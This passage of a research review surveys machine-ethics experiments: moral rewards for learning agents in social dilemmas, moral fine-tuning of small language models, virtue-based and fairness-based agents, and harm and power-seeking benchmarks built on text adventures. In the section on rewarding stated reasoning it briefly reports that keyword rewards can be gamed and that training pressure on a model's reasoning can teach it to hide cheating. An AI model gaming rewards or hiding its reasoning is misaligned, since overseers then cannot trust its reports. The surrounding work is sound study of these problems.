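Tennant and colleagues measured social outcomes by the total payoff, the equality of the payoffs and the payoff of the worse-off player. Any pairing of the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed learners did best on all three measures. Two players who cooperated in all 10,000 rounds would earn 30,000 each, and two who always defected would earn 20,000 each. If one exploited the other throughout, the exploiter would earn 40,000 and the other player 10,000. Because a utilitarian learner's reward is the total payoff, it gets a higher reward when an opponent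 exploits it (50,000) than when both defect (40,000), although its own payoff is half as large.

The equality learner produced less equality than the learners with other moral rewards, partly because it had not finished learning. After 50,000 rounds, it cooperated fully with the utilitarian, deontological and kindness learners.

Selfish learners were less destructive in the other two games. They achieved mutual cooperation with the four cooperative learners in over 40 per cent of runs in the Volunteer's Dilemma and over 55 per cent in the Stag Hunt. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the payoffs, which remove either fear or greed as a motive for defecting.

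Incomplete learning is another possible explanation. In the Stag Hunt, a selfish agent earns 5 by cooperating with a cooperator and only 4 by defecting, yet selfish learners ended up exploiting other learners in up to 43 per cent of runs. They learned to cooperate against a fixed program that always cooperates, so the problem may lie in the early rounds, when a learning opponent moves unpredictably. While both players move at random, cooperating and defecting each earn 3 on average in the Stag Hunt and the Volunteer's Dilemma, so early experience favours neither. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 3 on average and cooperating earns 2.

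The appendix contains another case in which the selfish learner missed its best strategy. Its opponent was Tit for Tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move. With the agents' discount factor of 0.9, always cooperating with Tit for Tat is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30, while always defecting is worth 4 + 0.9 × 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 22. A purely selfish agent should cooperate, but the selfish learner defected in every run. The experiment may therefore make a moral reward look more necessary for cooperation than it is, because a selfish agent that learned for longer might also cooperate with Tit for Tat.

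### Choosing partners in a mixed population

People can often choose whom to deal with, which experiments with only two agents don't allow. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, let 16 agents choose their partners. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw the others' latest moves, chose a partner and played a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A cooperator now received 0 against a defector, and two defectors received 1 each.

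They dropped the mixed learner and added an antisocial counterpart for each moral type. The anti-utilitarian agent, for example, minimises the total payoff, and the aggressive agent gets a reward for every defection. With the selfish agent, that made nine types. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each other type. The results are averages over 20 runs.

Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority reached about 70 per cent cooperation. A deontological majority reached only about 60 per cent, although the deontological agents themselves almost always cooperated. They tended to choose anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, which then exploited them, and they received the lowest game payoffs of any type.

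The rule penalises defecting against someone who has just cooperated, so an agent that only meets defectors can never break it. In the experiment, each agent made a random move 5 per cent of the time, so even a deontological agent that had learned its rule perfectly would defect by accident in 2.5 per cent of its games. Its average penalty per game would be 0.025 × 5 = 0.125 with a partner that had just cooperated, and zero with one that had just defected. This gives the agent an incentive to meet defectors, which resembles the norm avoidance that Alcaraz studied, except that here the agent harms mainly itself. Changing the penalty would not remove the incentive, but a small reward for cooperating with cooperators might.

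Selfish agents mostly defected. They cooperated most often, nearly 40 per cent of the time, in populations where most agents valued equality, even though those populations cooperated less overall than populations with a majority of any other moral type. The number of cooperators in a population is therefore a poor predictor of how a selfish newcomer will learn to behave.

An earlier experiment by Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi found that partner choice could produce cooperation even among purely selfish agents, because cooperators attract more partners. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) proves, for two rules of partner selection, that this requires agents to differ in how often they cooperate. If every agent cooperates equally often, agents have no reason to prefer one partner to another, so an agent gains nothing by cooperating. In the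 paper's model, populations end up mostly near full cooperation or full defection.

### Fine-tuning a language model

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used the same kinds of reward to train a language model in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*. Developers usually align language models using people's ratings of their answers, which leaves the values implicit. Tennant and colleagues wanted to state the values explicitly in a reward that anyone could inspect.

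Their model was Gemma2-2b-it, a small 2024 model with about two billion parameters. The prompt included a table of payoffs and both players' previous moves. They labelled the moves "action1" and "action2" and never mentioned cooperation, defection or the Prisoner's Dilemma, which made it harder for the model to repeat something about the game from its training data. They asked which action would achieve the highest possible score and told the model to answer with only the action's name.

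Tennant and colleagues trained the model with PPO for 1,000 episodes. The number of parameters they adjusted was about 5 per cent of the number in the original model. Its opponent was Tit for Tat in some runs and a second model that was also learning in others. They used four basic rewards, with the same payoffs as in the 2024 study. The table shows what the model receives if its opponent cooperated in the previous round.

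| Reward | Both cooperate | Model cooperates, opponent defects | Model defects, opponent cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Deontological | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Game plus deontological | 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

If the opponent defected in the previous round, the penalty of 3 does not apply. Any answer other than the two permitted actions gets −6 under every reward.

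Against Tit for Tat, the model trained on the game reward learned to defect, while the utilitarian model learned to cooperate. The deontological model almost never defected against a cooperator and also cooperated more than its rule required. The model with the combined reward cooperated about half the time but avoided defecting against cooperators. This fits the table, where cooperating earns a higher combined reward after the opponent has cooperated. After a defection, the combined reward is just the game payoff, so defecting earns more. In any single round, the combined reward is therefore higher for the move Tit for Tat would make. Results were similar when two models trained together, with slightly more defection under the utilitarian and combined rewards.

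The model seems to have been instructed to maximise its own score even when the reward was utilitarian or deontological. The moral rewards therefore trained it to act against the most natural reading of its instructions. Stating the moral aim in the prompt would have shown whether the model could follow that aim.

To test whether a model could unlearn a selfish strategy, Tennant and colleagues trained it on the game reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. By "unlearning" they mean changing the model's priorities, not making it forget how to be selfish. The models became more cooperative, though less so than models trained on a moral reward for all 1,000 episodes. In later tests, the two groups behaved similarly. These results are encouraging, but the selfish habit was only 500 episodes old and came from the same kind of light training. A habit acquired during a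 model's original training could be harder to change.

### Transfer to other games

Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained models on four new games against an opponent that moved at random. They renamed the actions "action3" and "action4" and measured moral regret, which is the highest moral reward available minus the moral reward the model received.

The deontological model almost always followed its rule in the new games. But the rule depends only on the opponent's last move, not on the payoffs, so it is the same in every game. A model could follow it by copying the opponent's last move, without using the payoffs.

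The test was harder for the utilitarian model, because its best move can change with the payoffs. It cooperated in almost every situation, even in the game Defective Coordination, where maximising the total payoff required defecting. Tennant and colleagues suggest that it had learned a bias towards cooperation because cooperation was always best in its training game. The cooperative action still had the lower number in the renamed games, so the model might even have learned to choose the lower-numbered action.

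Other tests suggest that the models had learned something about the labels. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2" after training, the models' behaviour changed. When given unrelated prompts with the original labels and no payoffs, the models often chose the labels in the same pattern as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An and Du add that the training and test games were too similar to establish that the model had generalised a moral framework.

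To compute a utilitarian reward, an agent needs both players' payoffs or good estimates of them, which it will rarely have outside a game. For the deontological reward, it only needs to remember the other player's last move, but somebody must decide which real-world actions count as defecting.

Fine-tuning on examples is an alternative to reward. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates the best moves for a selfish player and for *homo moralis*, then trains GPT-4o to copy them in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the players move in turn. *Homo moralis*, a model of motivation by the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, gives weight 1 − κ to the player's actual payoff and κ to the payoff the player would get if everyone acted the same way. In the simultaneous game with the payoffs above, defecting against a cooperator is worth 4(1 − κ) +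 1κ = 4 − 3κ, and cooperating is worth 3. Such a player therefore cooperates with a cooperator when κ exceeds 1/3, and the same threshold applies against a defector.

### Rewarding the stated reasoning

Because a model that outputs only "action1" gives no reason for its choice, An and Du also rewarded the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model from 2025, and 680 ambiguous dilemmas from an existing dataset. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned through each dilemma as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and chose an action under each theory. An and Du treated these choices as the correct answers.

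The reward for each answer has two parts:

- 3 for the action that matches the chosen theory, −1 for the other action and −3 for an unclear answer.
- 0.3 for each keyword associated with the theory that appears in the reasoning, up to a maximum of 2.

The right action with no keywords gets a reward of 3, and the wrong action with the maximum number of keywords gets −1 + 2 = 1. An and Du argue that the model therefore cannot gain by using the right vocabulary while making the wrong decision. This holds when training compares a right answer with a wrong one. But their training method, group relative policy optimisation, samples four answers to each dilemma and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If all four choose the wrong action, their rewards differ only because of the keywords, and the model learns to use more keywords.

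An and Du found large gains for utilitarianism and deontology after training on 119 dilemmas where the theories disagreed and testing on 50 others. The deontological score peaked halfway through training, then fell. Virtue ethics had the highest score before training, 0.586, and training lowered it. The scores are the model's agreement with each theory, rescaled to add up to 1, so the final utilitarian score of 0.964 doesn't mean that the model made the utilitarian choice 96 per cent of the time. An and Du also report the best score on the test dilemmas at any point in training, which makes the improvement look larger than it would on new dilemmas.

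Counting keywords is a crude way to assess reasoning, so Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge it. The judge scored the reasoning on its quality, its consistency with deontological ethics and whether it supported the chosen action, with a penalty for trying to game the score. Singh added half of this score to the payoff from the Prisoner's Dilemma, and trained three models from 2024, with 8, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

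Nobody had checked the judge's scores against human judgments. A model can learn whatever style the judge scores highly, such as longer answers or mentions of famous theories, or it can adopt the judge's moral opinions. The penalty for mismatched actions discourages only the most obvious empty talk. Singh also cites research by Baker and colleagues, who found that training pressure on a model's written reasoning can teach it to hide its cheating instead of stopping.

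A judge is also of little use if it gives every answer nearly the same score. The scores for a model with two billion parameters averaged 0.56 with a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the reward gave the model almost no information about how to improve. For the largest model, the standard deviation was 0.05, and rewarding the reasoning worked about as well as rewarding the action.

Neither kind of reward clearly improved the models' moral judgment. On 200 questions from ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral judgments, the largest model's accuracy fell from 78 per cent to 66.5 per cent with either reward. Singh confirmed that the drop came from different answers rather than badly formatted ones. In 30 scenarios inspired by a benchmark of text adventure games, the largest model made slightly more ethical choices after moral training, but the nine-billion-parameter model made slightly less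 ethical ones. Moral training also made the largest model considerably more resistant to hostile prompting, but not immune to it.

### Whether cooperation is ethics

An agent that learns to cooperate in a matrix game may not have learned anything about ethics. Suppose two firms play the Prisoner's Dilemma from the 2023 study, where cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means cutting them. The utilitarian reward is 6 if both keep prices high and 4 if both cut them, so utilitarian agents will fix prices. If high prices also leave customers worse off by 4, the total is only 2, and a utilitarian who counted everyone affected would cut prices. Kind and deontological agents would fix prices too, because their rewards depend only on how they treat each other.

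The choice of games also makes the theories hard to tell apart. In all three games used in 2023, cooperating raises the total payoff whatever the opponent does. Utilitarian and kindness learners therefore had no reason to behave differently, and their identical results don't show that either had learned a particular theory. The rewards also only partly match the theories they are named after. Conditional cooperation is closer to reciprocity than to Kant's ethics, in which a duty still holds when someone else has broken it. Rewarding every cooperative move leaves out the judgment that virtue ethicists expect of a kind person, who might refuse to help with a fraud.

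Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have "very simplified forms of ethical systems" and present the work as a starting point. Social dilemmas are still relevant to ethics, because many moral rules, such as those about paying taxes and keeping promises, require people to give up a private gain that would leave everyone worse off if they all took it. When agents could choose their partners, a deontological majority sought out defectors but a utilitarian majority did not. A designer would want to know about this difference before deploying many copies of one agent.

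The moral meaning of a move can also depend on information that the payoffs leave out. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) gave language model agents social dilemmas framed as decisions about protecting privacy, polluting less or reporting honestly under a contract. The agents' behaviour varied with the framing, the type of game and whether their survival was at risk. An agent trained only on a payoff table never learns to recognise such differences. In experiments where agents share food or medicine in a simulated world, the moves have at least some of this moral meaning.

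## Virtue and fairness in agents that share resources

In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) tested what he believes are the first working agents based solely on virtue ethics. The tests took place in BridgeWorld, a simulated group of islands where an agent that gives away food may starve, and an agent that tries to rescue a drowning neighbour may drown too.

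Virtue ethics is harder to program than consequentialism or deontology. A consequentialist program can rank actions by their results, and a deontological one can look up a rule. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse defines a right action as what a virtuous agent would characteristically do in the circumstances, which doesn't help a programmer who has no virtuous agent to copy. Stenseke therefore starts from eudaimonia, Aristotle's word for flourishing, and treats virtues as the traits that help an agent achieve it. The designer decides what flourishing means for the agent, and the agent learns the traits from experience.

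### Three virtues on five islands

A hundred agents live on a central island. Food grows on only one of the four islands around it, and the location changes every four days. Each day, every agent crosses a bridge to one of these islands, with a 10 per cent chance of falling into the water. An agent that finds food gains 1.25 units, and every agent eats one unit a day. An agent with less than one unit at mealtime starves.

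Each agent has three virtues, stored as numbers between −1 and 1 so that each can have a mean between two extremes.

| Virtue | At −1 | At 1 | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Deceitful | Truthful | Above 0, the agent tells others where the food is if it knows. Below 0, it lies. |
| Generosity | Selfish | Selfless | Above 0, the agent gives food to a beggar. Below 0, it refuses. |
| Courage | Cowardly | Reckless | The agent attempts a rescue if its courage is greater than the strength of the current. |

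The strength of the current, S, is a random number between −1 and 1. A rescue succeeds with probability (1 − S) / 2, and a failed rescue kills both agents. These rules determine the best level of courage. If every agent has a courage of 0, they attempt half of all rescues and three quarters of those succeed, so each fall causes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.75 deaths on average. If every agent has a courage of 1, they attempt every rescue and half of them fail, so each fall causes one death on average, the same as if no agent ever attempted a rescue.

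Courage therefore has a real mean in this world, but generosity and honesty do not. An agent with a generosity of 0.1 gives food to any beggar who asks, even if the agent then starves. Stenseke allows that honesty in BridgeWorld may simply be good, with no harmful excess.

### How experience and exemplars change the virtues

Whenever an agent responds to a request, the program checks whether the response served the agent's goal. If it did, the relevant virtue moves 0.1 further from zero. If not, the virtue moves toward zero. For example, an agent's generosity rises from 0.3 to 0.4 when it earns praise for sharing food.

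This rule works less well for courage. An agent with a courage of −0.2 will still attempt a rescue in calm water. If others praise the agent for this, the rule as Stenseke describes it would lower the agent's courage to −0.3, making it less likely to attempt the next rescue. The program also considers the action and the current, so it may handle this case better than the description suggests.

Stenseke compared three goals. Selfish agents count it as a success when they refuse to share food or to attempt a rescue. Praise-seeking agents try to earn praise and avoid blame from others, who praise honesty, sharing and rescues. The third goal combines selfish and selfless aims.

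In some runs, agents could also learn from exemplars. In Linda Zagzebski's theory, people recognise moral exemplars through admiration, but Stenseke's agents identify them by a score. The program pairs each agent with another at random, and if both have the same goal and the other agent has achieved more of it, the first copies all three of the other's virtues. A selfish agent therefore copies agents that have pursued the same selfish goal more successfully.

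### Deaths under each goal

The program replaces every agent that dies. The new agent usually gets the average virtues of two randomly chosen agents, but 5 per cent of the time it gets random virtues. Because the population never dies out, Stenseke measured deaths instead of survival time. He ran each condition ten times for 1,000 days, and every agent in a population had the same goal.

He divided the death rates by five to make his graphs easier to read, and his published averages seem to include this division. A selfish population should lose about ten agents a day to drowning alone, but its published death rate is 3.0. The table multiplies the published averages by five to undo this.

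| Goal | Deaths per day | Deaths per day with exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| None (no learning) | 12.3 | not tested |
| Selfish | 15.2 | 20.4 |
| Praise-seeking | 11.1 | 11.4 |
| Selfish–selfless hybrid | 9.2 | 9.0 |

Exemplars made the selfish population worse off. Since selfish agents already let everyone drown, the extra deaths must have come from starvation. Lying may explain this, because the selfish goal neither rewards nor punishes it. An agent that copies a high scorer also copies whether it lies, so lying could spread even though it had nothing to do with the high score.

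Praise-seeking agents did only slightly better than agents without a goal, which did not learn. The difference could be due to chance, because the runs without learning varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.5 deaths per day. Stenseke attributes the weak result to praise encouraging recklessness and self-sacrifice. By the calculation above, a fully reckless population loses as many agents to drowning as a selfish one, and its advantage comes from sharing food. Among the agents that did not learn, reckless ones still died more often and so had less influence on the next generation.

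The hybrid goal probably did best because it kept agents away from both extremes. But the result also shows that "doing well" in this experiment can mean either meeting an agent's own standard or keeping deaths low. A praise-seeking agent can meet its own standard while its neighbours drown in failed rescues, and only Stenseke's count of deaths shows this.

That count is a utilitarian measure, and the agents learn from outcomes, so a critic could argue that the design is really consequentialist. Stenseke replies that the agent's character produces its actions, even though outcomes guide its learning. But the same is true of any trained policy, including that of a delivery robot that has learned to cross the courtyard. His design differs in having three named traits, which an inspector can read more easily than a table of Q-values.

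### A pull towards a preferred policy

Stenseke's agents learn their virtues from a reward. Affinity-based reinforcement learning, which pulled the delivery robot towards a model policy, leaves the reward unchanged. In *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022), Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues proposed using this method, which Charl Maree and Christian Omlin had developed, to give agents virtues. Written out, the agent maximises

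J = E(R) − λL, where L = (1/M) Σ ( π(a) − π₀(a) )².

Here π₀ is the model policy, the sum runs over the M actions, and λ sets how strongly the agent is pulled towards π₀. Maree and Omlin used the method to train investment agents with different personalities. All of them maximised profit, but the conscientious agent preferred property and the extraverted one preferred stocks.

Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues take their main example from *Papers, Please*, a video game in which an immigration officer has to feed a family and can accept bribes. Suppose the model policy accepts 5 per cent of bribes, and each bribe adds b to the reward. The officer's best policy is then to accept a bribe with probability

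0.05 + b / (2λ),

up to a maximum of 1. With λ = 10, the officer accepts 10 per cent of bribes worth 1, 55 per cent of bribes worth 10, and every bribe worth 19 or more. The agent's honesty therefore has a price, which the designer sets through λ.

The model policy can also vary with the state, so that an officer with a dying relative behaves differently from one whose family is well. To allow this, Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues suggest replacing L with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Galashov and colleagues had already used to keep a policy close to a given one. If the model policy never accepts bribes, any policy that sometimes does has an infinite penalty, so the preference becomes an absolute rule.

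*Symbolic Explanation of Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Markov Models* (2022) presents the model policy as a built-in interpretation of the agent's behaviour. But the paper's model policy is the same in every state, so an observer can learn from it how often the officer takes bribes, but not which ones. An officer who takes 5 per cent of the bribes offered might take only the largest, which may come from the people with the most to hide.

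Ghasemi and Crowley describe a test in a simplified game based on *Papers, Please*. The agent chose the virtuous action more often as λ increased, and its behaviour approached the model policy when λ was large. This held for different probabilities of arrest. These results follow from the formula, so the test shows that the method works as designed. However, the method would work equally well with a model policy that accepted 95 per cent of bribes.

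### Fairness as part of the reward

Fairness is easier to specify than courage because a program can compare what each agent receives. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues did this in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), using a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. With two agents, agent i's reward becomes

r_i − α max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β max(r_i − r_j, 0).

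The α term penalises having less than the other agent, and the β term penalises having more. If one agent has 10 apples, the other has 4, and both α and β are 0.5, the richer agent's reward is 10 − 3 = 7 and the poorer one's is 4 − 3 = 1.

The two terms can encourage cooperation in different ways. In a game where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, the dislike of having more than others led agents to do their share of the cleaning. In a game where overpicking stops apples from growing back, the dislike of having less than others led agents to punish those who took too many. But an agent can also reduce inequality by destroying what others have, and the formula alone doesn't distinguish this from sharing.

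Julia Haas's *Moral Gridworlds* (2020), a theoretical paper with no experiments, proposed a set of small worlds in which agents would learn to value moral considerations. Her main example was an agent that learns to trade off profit against fair dealing in a standard game from behavioural economics.

*Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a share of a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A purely selfish responder should accept any positive offer, but people typically offer 40 to 50 per cent and often reject offers below 20 per cent.

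The proposer could offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the money, and the responder chose one of the same numbers as the minimum it would accept. Each agent kept one Q-table for its payoff and another for fairness, which gave a reward r whenever both players received the same amount. The agent chose the action with the highest value of

(1 − ω) Q_payoff + ω Q_fairness,

where ω is the weight on fairness.

Even with no weight on fairness, both players chose 0.5 about 85 per cent of the time. As ω and r increased, proposers almost always offered half. Responders were less predictable. With r = 0.2, most demanded half at ω = 0.2, most would accept 0.3 at ω = 0.5, and most demanded half again at ω = 0.8. Zhang and colleagues call the responders in the middle range of ω "forgiving".

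A short calculation helps explain this pattern. Once proposers offer half, the responder's minimum matters only when a proposer makes a low offer by accident. Accepting 0.3 is worth 0.3(1 − ω) to the responder. Rejecting it leaves both players with nothing, which counts as equal and is worth 0.2ω. If we ignore later rounds, accepting is better when ω is below 0.6. When ω is very low, however, proposers take advantage of a responder that accepts 0.3, so the responder does better by rejecting such offers.

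Responders are thus stricter at high ω because they prefer both players getting nothing to an unequal split. At ω = 1, they chose all three minimums about equally often. One of these is 0.8, so they rejected an equal split in about a third of rounds, and both players got nothing. The equality learner of Tennant and colleagues had a similar flaw, since it valued mutual defection as highly as mutual cooperation.

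In another version, only the responder gave any weight to fairness, and the proposer saw only its own previous offer. When that weight was small, the proposer offered 0.3 and the responder accepted. With a larger weight, they settled on equal splits, although the proposer still maximised only its own payoff.

### Testing whether a trait persists

Few people would call that proposer fair, even though it behaves fairly. Ghasemi and Crowley argue that methods based on rules or a single reward do not capture this difference. In their view, rules work poorly in ambiguous or changing situations and do not build lasting habits, while a single reward hides conflicts between values. They propose treating ethics as a stable disposition of the policy and testing it by replacing the agent's partners or changing its incentives.

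They report no experiments, but the tests could work as follows. If the selfish proposer kept learning against a responder that accepted anything, its offers would probably fall to 0.3. The immigration officer would become less honest as bribes got larger. Stenseke's agents never faced such a test, because every agent in a population had the same goal. Adding a few selfish agents to a praise-seeking population would show whether generosity survives when others exploit it.

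The agent has to keep learning during the incentive test, because a fixed policy does not respond to rewards and would pass however it had been trained. Persistence is not enough for virtue, because greed can persist too, and a good trait sometimes ought to change. Suppose a failed rescue in BridgeWorld killed the rescuer only half the time. Attempting a rescue would then reduce expected deaths whenever its chance of success exceeded one third, so the best level of courage would rise from 0 to 1/3. An agent that kept its courage at 0 would have a stable disposition, but it would let people drown whom it should have tried to save.

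Aristotle described practical wisdom as the ability to judge what a situation calls for. Ghasemi and Crowley suggest a program that first blocks forbidden actions and then chooses between a virtue-based policy and a utilitarian one, learning from social interaction when to use each. But the program still needs feedback on which choices were good. Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether such a system can avoid reducing ethics to a single reward again, and suggest that this problem may be a limitation of standard reinforcement learning itself.

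For now, a virtue in code is still a number that depends on the designer's choices, such as the model policy's 5 per cent, the reward for equal payoffs or the definition of flourishing. Stenseke's agents can change how brave they are but not what they count as flourishing. Children don't choose their upbringing either, but as adults they can reject the idea of a good life that their parents taught them.

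## Harm and power-seeking in text adventure games

Most of the worlds described so far contain only a few morally significant acts, which researchers added for the experiment. Commercial text adventures, which were written to entertain, contain thousands. The player reads a description of a scene and answers in words, so one game can include theft, blackmail, rescue and cruelty to animals.

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) turned 25 text adventures by Infocom, a leading games company of the 1980s, into a test of moral behaviour. The games have 1,838 locations, compared with 12 in the text worlds of Al Nahian and colleagues. The player types commands such as "open window" and earns points for solving puzzles.

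### What the annotations record

Students learned Infocom's programming language and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code, marking every morally significant event. Each annotation records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player's character or others, and how serious it is, from 1 to 3. Killing a person is rated bad for others at level 3, stealing at level 2, and eavesdropping at level 1. Saving a life is rated good for others at level 3, and getting drunk is rated bad for oneself at level 1.

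The students marked an event if at least one of several traditions, including utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, would consider it significant. They judged each act *pro tanto*, so an act with a bad aspect counted as bad even if something else outweighed that aspect. Breaking into a house therefore counted as bad even if the player did it to stop a murder.

The games often award points without regard to morality. In one scene the player earns points for killing a lizard gruesomely, and in another the player earns none for helping an old man. In expert-written walkthroughs, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were immoral.

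### A conscience that lowers action values

Hendrycks and colleagues started with an existing agent called CALM. A small language model, GPT-2, suggests commands that fit the scene, and deep Q-learning estimates their values. They added a second language model, RoBERTa, trained on everyday moral judgments from the ETHICS benchmark. It reads each command as a sentence, such as "I steal egg.", and returns a score f(a) for how immoral it is. The corrected value is

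Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[ f(a) > τ ],

where c is the text of the scene and the last term is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. They set γ to 10 and τ to 0.39.

Suppose "steal egg" has a Q-value of 4 and "climb tree" has a Q-value of 3. The agent chooses commands with probabilities proportional to e^Q, so it steals the egg 73 per cent of the time. The correction lowers the Q-value of stealing to −6 and its probability to about 0.01 per cent. This is almost a ban, like the Pac-Man supervisor's, except that a trained model determines which commands are banned.

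In the table, a trained agent's immorality is the sum of the severity levels of all its harm to others in one run of up to 100 actions. The runs started from five different points in each game.

| Agent | Game completed | Immorality | Immorality per 1% completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among suggested commands | 0.88% | 2.75 | 3.12 |
| CALM, game points only | 3.68% | 3.13 | 0.85 |
| CALM with moral penalty in the reward | 3.68% | 2.15 | 0.58 |
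| CALM with conscience | 3.64% | 1.90 | 0.52 |
| CALM with conscience using the true annotations | 3.52% | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Expert routes | 100% | 14.12 | 0.14 |

The conscience reduced immorality by 39 per cent with almost no loss of progress. (The paper's text gives 64 per cent, which doesn't match its tables.) It also reduced immoral acts throughout training, so the agent did less harm while exploring.

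However, agents that complete less than 4 per cent of a game can't show whether behaving ethically makes it harder to finish. The expert routes include few unnecessary immoral acts but still score 14.12 for immorality, so the games do seem to require some harm. The agent trained on points was only slightly more immoral than the random one, which suggests that most of its harm came from trying things out rather than pursuing points. Agents built around a similar command generator still struggled years later. *Persona Dynamics* (2025), which gave such agents different personality traits, reports scores for only 15 of the games, because in the other ten every personality failed to score in over 90 per cent of attempts.

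Hendrycks and colleagues found that correcting the Q-values worked better than putting a penalty in the reward. With the true annotations, the reward penalty reduced immorality only to 1.26. But that penalty was 0.5 per immoral act, while the correction was 10, so the penalty may have been too small, like an insufficient weight in the public civility game. They also note that a reward penalty has the advantage of accounting for an action's consequences. The conscience's only input is the command, so "take lamp" gets the same score whoever owns the lamp.

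### Confining the agent to acceptable commands

Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, applied moral judgment earlier, to the list of commands the agent can choose from. Their judge was Delphi, a model with 11 billion parameters trained on 1.7 million moral judgments. Delphi was too slow to consult at every step, so they used it to prepare the training data for the much smaller model that suggests commands. Each example in that data counts in proportion to

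1 − P(bad),

where P(bad) is Delphi's probability that the action is bad. If Delphi gives stabbing a guard a probability of 0.9, the example has a tenth of its normal influence, and the small model learns to suggest stabbing less often.

Their agent, GALAD, then learns from game points alone. The Pac-Man filter blocked moves that the trained policy relied on. GALAD avoids this problem because it trains with the restricted list from the start. The restriction makes harmful commands less likely but not impossible.

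GALAD completed 3.76 per cent of the games with a harm score of 1.26, compared with 3.39 per cent and 1.48 for agents using the conscience developed by Hendrycks and colleagues. These harm scores do not account for severity, so they are not comparable with those in the table above. Ammanabrolu and colleagues report a 25 per cent reduction in harm per unit of progress, while harm itself fell by 15 per cent. When they reversed the training to favour unacceptable commands, harm rose to 2.20 and progress fell slightly, to 3.49 per cent, so behaving badly did not help in the parts of the games these agents reached.

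### Violations, harm and power in MACHIAVELLI

MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues released in 2023, uses 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than 572,000 scenes. The player picks from a list of actions instead of typing commands. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) points out that philosophers do not debate whether it is permissible to step on babies, and recommends such games because language can describe subtler situations than a grid world can.

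Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tested several kinds of agent on ten of the benchmark's 30 test games. They scored the agents with labels that combine the judgments of several experts. The benchmark has three measures:

- Ethical violations: the number of scenes in which the player does something on a list of wrongs, such as deceiving, killing, stealing or spying. The full list has 13 types, and Mujtaba and colleagues studied the ten most common.
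- Disutility: the number of scenes in which the player's action makes other characters worse off.
- Power: the player's physical impact, economic impact, social influence and influence on well-being, added up over all scenes.

For k runs of a policy π, power is

Power(π) = (1/k) Σ ( E_physical + E_money + E_well-being + E_social ),

where each E is the total for one run. The formula adds money to social influence, although they have no natural common unit. A high score is not necessarily bad either, since a character who earns an honest wage also gains economic power. The count of violations ignores severity, so a white lie counts as much as a murder.

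The reinforcement learning agent trained separately on each game. A second version of this agent had a conscience like the one in Jiminy Cricket, with separate judgments of immorality, disutility and power. The language model agent was LLaMA 2 7B, a small model from 2023, whereas Pan and colleagues had used GPT-4. In the table, 100 is the random agent's score.

| Agent | Points, % of maximum | Violations | Disutility | Power |
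|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning, points only | 29.7 | 162 | 177 | 164 |
| Reinforcement learning with conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 104 | 98 | 101 |
| Language model with ethical prompt | 12.4 | 97 | 101 | 99 |

The language model scored barely more points than the random agent, so its low number of violations is weak evidence of ethical behaviour. The ethical prompt told the model to be altruistic and humble and not to lie, steal or harm anyone. The prompt left out the list of goals and asked only which action best fitted this description, so the test does not show how the model would balance ethics against success.

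### Whether reward and ethics conflict

The agent trained on points alone scored more than twice as many points as the random agent and committed about 60 per cent more violations. Mujtaba and colleagues describe a necessary trade-off between reward and ethics, but their figures suggest that the conflict is limited and that most of the wrongdoing was unnecessary for scoring points. Adding the conscience reduced the agent's score by only 7 per cent and removed about nine tenths of the extra violations.

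Some of the increase may also come from longer runs. The scores are totals, so an agent that survives longer and visits more scenes has more chances to do everything the benchmark counts, including lying, stealing and earning money. All 15 measures rose, by between 30 and 97 per cent. Violations per scene would be a better measure of the agent's conduct. The results also varied widely between games. The agent's average score for stealing was 134, with a standard deviation of 144.

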